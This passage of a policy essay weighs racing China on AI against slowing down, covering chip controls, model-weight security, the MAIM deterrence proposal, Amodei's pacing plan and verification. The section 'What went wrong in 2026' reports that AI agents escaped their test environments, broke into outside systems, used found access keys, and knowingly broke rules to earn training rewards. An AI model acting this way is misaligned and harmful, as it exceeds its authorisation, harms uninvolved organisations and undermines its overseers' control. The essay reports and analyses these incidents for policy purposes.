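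Whether the United States should accept the trade also depends on how much speed lowers S, which nobody has measured. Racing passes the test in the original example if it adds 1 percentage point of risk, but fails if it adds the 15 percent that Roussel and colleagues assume, even if speed guarantees an American lead. A guaranteed lead would be worth that much risk only if a rival's win would destroy at least 75 percent of the future's value.

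The formula treats both countries as equally careful. Suppose a Chinese-led project would have a 15 percent chance of catastrophe and an American-led one 5 percent, and that American speed doesn't change the Chinese figure. The acceptable increase in American risk would then be about 3.9 percentage points, compared with 2.9 in the original example. A more careless rival is a reason to accept somewhat more risk, but the acceptable increase would shrink if American speed made that rival even more careless.

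The test can also include Aschenbrenner's plan. Suppose racing adds 5 points of risk, but the lead it brings would allow a later slowdown for safety work that removes 3 of them. The net increase is 2 points, which passes. But if there is only an even chance that the government will use its lead this way, the expected increase is 3.5 points, which fails. In this example, hurrying now is justified only if the government is at least about 70 percent likely to slow down later.

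### What went wrong in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped from their test environments. According to Parrack, they then broke into Hugging Face, took over a German software wiki to use as a message board, and collected data from the US Census Bureau with access keys they had found online. Parrack also reports that they got into a private portal for Australian Medicare statistics and a parks app in New South Wales. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents.

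Other developers had problems too. Anthropic, for example, has published an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving AI agents. Rendall and colleagues cite METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack among the evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to earn the rewards used in their training. People found the agents and stopped them, so none of these incidents was a lasting loss of control. But the agents affected organisations that had no part in the tests, which made the danger less hypothetical.

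OpenAI paused training more than once and cancelled the release of a new model over safety concerns. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, pauses and the cancelled release delayed the company by weeks to months. He therefore thinks a steadier pace might get a laboratory just as far as a sprint.

For example, a company that works at full speed but loses two months a year to emergencies makes ten months of progress. A company that works at 85 percent of full speed and has no emergencies makes slightly more. But a slower company would still have some accidents, and if it loses even one month a year to them, it makes less progress than the faster one. Its rivals might also keep working while it deals with an accident. Parrack's argument works only if slowing down prevents most of the failures that cause long delays.

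### Did competition cause the failures?

The incidents show that a leading company's safeguards failed while it was competing hard. That doesn't prove the race makes companies careless, because OpenAI might have made the same mistakes with no competitors. Agents with these abilities are new, and nobody has much experience of containing them. If competition did hurry the company, the pressure may have come more from Anthropic or Google than from China.

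OpenAI's response is also evidence against the simplest account of a race to the bottom, because the company gave up training time and a release when its rivals could have taken advantage. However, it did so after its agents had entered other people's systems, so competition may still have weakened its earlier precautions.

Company records would be better evidence of whether competition makes developers careless. If it does, we would expect them to shorten tests or grant more exceptions to their safety rules in the weeks after a rival releases a strong model, and to have more accidents afterwards. Researchers could separate the effect of Chinese competition from that of American competition by comparing what happens after each country's releases. AI companies could give independent investigators the dates of their tests, exceptions and accidents without revealing how their models work.

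## Other ways to avoid falling behind

A government afraid of losing to China has at least five options besides developing frontier AI faster: keep chips from its rival, guard its own models against theft, repair its weak points and use AI more widely, threaten to sabotage a dangerous project abroad, or negotiate limits. If some combination of these would give similar protection with less danger, the fifth premise of the case for speed is false.

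| Option | Loss it mainly guards against | What it costs | How it fails | How soon it acts | Needs China's consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Military and economic loss that depends on large amounts of compute | Lost sales, Chinese retaliation | Smuggling, rented chips, Chinese factories | Months for rented chips, years for chipmaking | No |
| Security for models and research | A rival copying the leader's work | Slower, less convenient research | Disloyal staff, unknown software flaws | Months for the basics, years for protection against a state | No |
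| Adoption and defence | Cyberattacks, slow growth | Staff, training, repairs | Slow institutions, attackers with better models | Weeks for urgent repairs, years for whole industries | No |
| Threatened sabotage | A rival's permanent dominance | Risk of war, and American projects become targets too | Hidden projects, false alarms | When a rival gets close | No, but China has to believe the threat |
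| Agreement | Accidents, misuse and the race itself | Limits on American AI as well | Cheating, or talks that collapse | Months for a hotline, years for limits on compute | Yes |

### Chip controls and their record

A Chinese laboratory with fewer chips runs fewer experiments and serves fewer customers. Export controls have worked best on the equipment that chipmakers need. Only ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and since 2019 the American and Dutch governments have kept it from selling them to China. In December 2024 Washington also banned sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips use. 80,000 Hours reports that Huawei had Chinese-made memory for only about 16 percent of its 2026 AI chips, and relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes for the rest.

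Controls on finished chips have leaked more. One smuggling network relabeled Nvidia chips with a made-up brand and moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth, or about 5,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. Chinese firms also legally bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026, because the cards fall just under the limits. These cards are weaker than the banned chips, but the comparison suggests that badly drawn rules can let more chips through than smuggling does.

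Renting servers abroad was the biggest channel. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 60 hard drives of training data in their suitcases. They planned to train a model on 300 rented servers and fly home with it. The American rule of November 2026 on foreign data centres is meant to stop this, but Kyle Chan warns in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* that enforcement means monitoring data centres across several countries. Enforcement can work, though. After Washington threatened to restrict Malaysia's own supply, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent, although some of that trade may have moved elsewhere.

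Chinese chipmakers are gaining share in their home market, but their total output is still small, at about a fiftieth of America's. If it doubled every year relative to American output, China would need between five and six years to catch up.

Chips are scarce, so American companies can sell to other customers the ones they can't sell to China, which limits what the controls cost them. Retaliation is a bigger worry. NDTV reports that China has used its control of rare earths to block a proposed rule that would have extended American sanctions to many more Chinese companies. The controls also don't remove the chips China already has, and they do little against an attack that needs only a few chips, such as a single break-in by a good hacking model.

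### Protecting models and research

A thief who copies a finished model avoids nearly all the cost of making it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo and colleagues, lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The methods range from bribing staff to exploiting flaws in the software that runs the model. The report recommends keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them.

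A model's size makes it harder to steal. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up a terabyte. If a company's network let only 100 megabytes a day leave for unapproved addresses, a thief would need about 27 years to send out the whole model. Someone could still carry it out of the building on a disk, and the limit would do little to protect ideas, since a description of a better training method fits in an email.

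Security work slows research, at least at first. Anthropic postponed its next training run until January partly to better secure the new model's weights, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Distillation needs other defences, because rivals copy answers that the company sells. Anthropic says Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. Companies have already added safeguards, and the government could also sanction the firms that benefit, but as of September the Trump administration had declined to do so.

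### Adoption and defence

American models can't protect a power company that never uses them to check its software. Suppose a Chinese model able to break into the company's network arrives six months after the first American one. If the company needs eight months with the American model to find and repair its flaws, it is exposed for two months. Finishing the repairs two months sooner would end that exposure just as effectively as extending the American lead by two months, and would also help against criminals and escaped AI agents.

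The weakness of this option is that defenders have to fix every important flaw, while an attacker needs only one. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that today's models can favour attackers (Asianet Newsable, *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms*). Early access helps defenders only if they have the staff to act on what they find. Funding for hospitals and small utilities may therefore improve safety more than another month at the frontier would. But it would do nothing about a rival whose AI was improving too fast to catch up with.

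### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) addresses that case. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, whose newspaper ad about winning the "AI War" had run less than two months earlier. They describe a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

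"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state seems close to AI that would let it dominate the others, a rival can corrupt its training runs with covert cyberattacks and, if that fails, attack the project's power supply or bomb its data centres. A state that expects this has little to gain from rushing to build superintelligence. The paper recommends that governments make the steps of escalation clear in advance and build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. China could make the same threat against an American project, so MAIM is also an argument against an American crash programme.

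Nuclear deterrence relies on responding to an attack that everyone can see, whereas under MAIM a government would have to strike first, based on a guess about its rival's software. Jason Ross Arnold makes this criticism in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), and RAND's Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also question the nuclear comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025).

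False alarms would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose a rival has a 5 percent chance of starting a dash each year, and spies would detect a real one 80 percent of the time but also raise an alarm in 10 percent of the years without one. Only about 30 percent of their alarms would be correct, so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually bomb a data centre that was not part of a dash.

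Sabotage might also only delay a project. MAIM is most credible as a last resort between governments that already talk to each other. It is a poor substitute for the other options, and it becomes less credible as states learn to hide or harden their data centres.

### Amodei's plan

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to combine several of these options with a slower pace. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: AI systems have been speeding up the development of their successors since the summer, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. Researchers now have models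 that can teach them more, and he believes an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

The first of the September plan's three steps is for each company to give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and how the finished models behave. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately.

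Second, companies in democracies could agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress. Competition law may forbid such agreements, so they would need a government waiver. Third, democracies could seek agreements with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third level is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, modelled on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles.

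In the November essay, Amodei proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of frontier development. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) explains that the government could block models that failed independent tests, and companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules.

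Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to develop later models. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exception for safety work.

If each new model has to help build the next, a 60-day wait allows at most about six generations a year, however fast the AI works, and a 90-day wait allows about four. Anthropic's figure of 14 days would allow 26. The wait has little effect when a generation takes many months to build, but would slow development a great deal if AI cut that time to weeks. It doesn't limit how much each generation improves on the last, so a company could still make one very large jump.

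A rival that ignored the rule would gain most at the same moment. If a generation took one month to build, an American company with a 60-day wait would finish one every three months while an unrestricted Chinese company finished three.

Amodei therefore pairs slower progress with measures to widen the lead. He wants to stop advanced chip sales to China, end smuggling and prevent distillation, and he supports three bills on these controls. The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment, the AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a say over chip sales, and the Chip Security Act would require ways to check where exported chips are. By his reasoning, each month these measures add to the lead gives democracies another month to spend on safety. If all the leading American companies copied Anthropic's six-week delay, that would use up at most a quarter of a six-month lead.

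### Objections in Washington

Trump replied that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. David Sacks argues that companies need no permission to slow down and that the threat of lawsuits already makes them pay for misbehaving models. The New Indian Express counters that OpenAI's agents attacked outsiders, so customers had no reason to punish the company, and that courts act only after the harm is done. Lawsuits can compensate people for ordinary damage, but not for a disaster large enough to bankrupt the company or worse.

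Sacks also points out that METR shares investors and staff with Anthropic. This is a real problem. Bank supervisors, by contrast, work for the government. A public agency could choose and pay the AI evaluators instead.

Others doubt that Anthropic should design the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and was preparing to go public. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that rules written for companies with large legal teams would keep newcomers out, and that Amodei says nothing about controlling the officials who would hold the kill switch.

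Some members of Congress think the plan does too little. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna wants a ban on self-improving AI and criminal penalties. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules.

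### Objections from safety advocates

Andrew Yoon of the safety group CivAI calls the proposed waiting periods "too fast" and says they would still let AI progress accelerate dramatically. They would allow four to six generations a year, which could indeed be much faster than today's pace. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think regulators can't yet tell which models will be dangerous, so approval could make companies look safe even if they carry on as before. The blogger thezvi, who supports much of the plan, worries that companies could game the risk reports and tests. He adds that companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, because they also want to protect their trade secrets.

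Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI accuses Anthropic of having lobbied for only one federal bill, an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei has since promised to make laws based on his five principles one of his top priorities. Once someone writes a strong bill, whether Anthropic backs it will be better evidence of its intentions than either essay.

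### Objections in Beijing

Chinese state media objected to the chip controls far more than to the evaluators. As Beijing sees it, Amodei is asking China to slow down and stay behind. WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society, who asks what cooperation on frontier safety would look like on those terms.

Distrust of Anthropic extends beyond officials. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a popular post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He says he has to join the "cruel arms race" because other companies would continue without him, which is much the same reason American researchers give.

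Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, suggests talking about shared vulnerability instead of authoritarian danger. America would give up nothing by doing this, but it wouldn't resolve the quarrel over chips. The New Indian Express column makes the more substantial suggestion that giving Beijing detailed evidence about incidents like the Hugging Face attack could do more to encourage restraint than cutting its chip supply. This draws on the racing model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a country that is behind stops racing once it fears catastrophe enough. According to the column, Amodei's September essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing such evidence.

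### Checking that both sides comply

Arms control has usually limited things the other side could see. The 1963 test ban covered nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, which were harder to detect from a distance. SALT worked because satellites could count missile launchers. Nobody can see from outside whether a data centre is improving an AI or answering customers' questions.

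Inspectors might count chips and check how their owners use them. Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would check that fingerprints from randomly chosen chips matched the record. The developer would not have to publish the model. If someone used 1 percent of a country's declared chips for a forbidden run, checking 300 random chips would catch at least one of them about 95 percent of the time.

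That works only for chips the inspectors know about, so they would also have to track chips from the factory onwards. Many existing chips would need new software or replacement. Better algorithms would weaken the limits too. If software becomes three times as efficient each year, a cap on compute has to fall by two thirds each year to hold capability steady. According to the New Indian Express, Amodei concedes that companies could game limits on inputs. Even so, inspectors could detect a large hidden project more easily than a small one, and large projects are the most worrying as long as frontier training takes enormous numbers of chips.

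### What the governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), unofficial meetings held since 2019 between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University had helped prepare for them. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

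After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue. The American name for the dialogue was "super intelligence" dialogue, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), while the Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November, the month in which Trump claimed the "joint guardrails" with Xi. The reporting channel could keep an escaped agent from being mistaken for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

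In the United States, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. The companies later promised to have minimum controls by the end of January 2027, so outsiders can at least check whether they meet that date. The accord does not limit the pace of development.

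The next agreements could be similarly narrow. Bill Bishop's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, drafted with an AI model, suggests quarterly meetings on dangers that neither country can deal with alone, such as engineered diseases and AI in nuclear command. MacCarthy and Schonander note that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refuses requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models do. China has its own reasons to fix that, and neither country would have to reveal its lead.

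### Where the options conflict

Controls can obstruct an agreement or help to get one. Jiang Tianjiao, the Fudan researcher who wants the controls lifted, told NDTV that talks on sensitive technical matters need mutual trust first. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that America should use the threat of throttling to encourage a mutual deal. These positions are compatible if Washington is willing to trade the controls away eventually. But Amodei wants a lead "as large as possible", and Beijing has little reason to bargain if the controls will stay whatever it does.

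Export controls also make verification harder over time. As long as Chinese laboratories depend on Nvidia, American officials can estimate their compute from sales records. Huawei chips that replace Nvidia ones are harder to count. Devices that report a chip's location might help, but Chinese regulators would probably object to an American design. They summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected security risks in its H20 chip. The two governments would need a tracking system that both could inspect.

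Secrecy also conflicts with inspection. Every evaluator with an employee's access is another person a foreign spy could recruit, and measures against theft can also keep inspectors out. Companies can reduce this conflict by letting evaluators work only on secure machines inside the building. The conflict is harder to resolve between countries, because the inspectors would work for the rival.

The United States could tighten chip controls, improve security and repair critical software without China's agreement, and the security improvements and software repairs would be useful even if China never raced. American companies could also adopt a waiting period now, while it would reduce their lead only slightly, but they could keep it through a rapid acceleration only if China accepted one too or had too few chips to exploit the delay.
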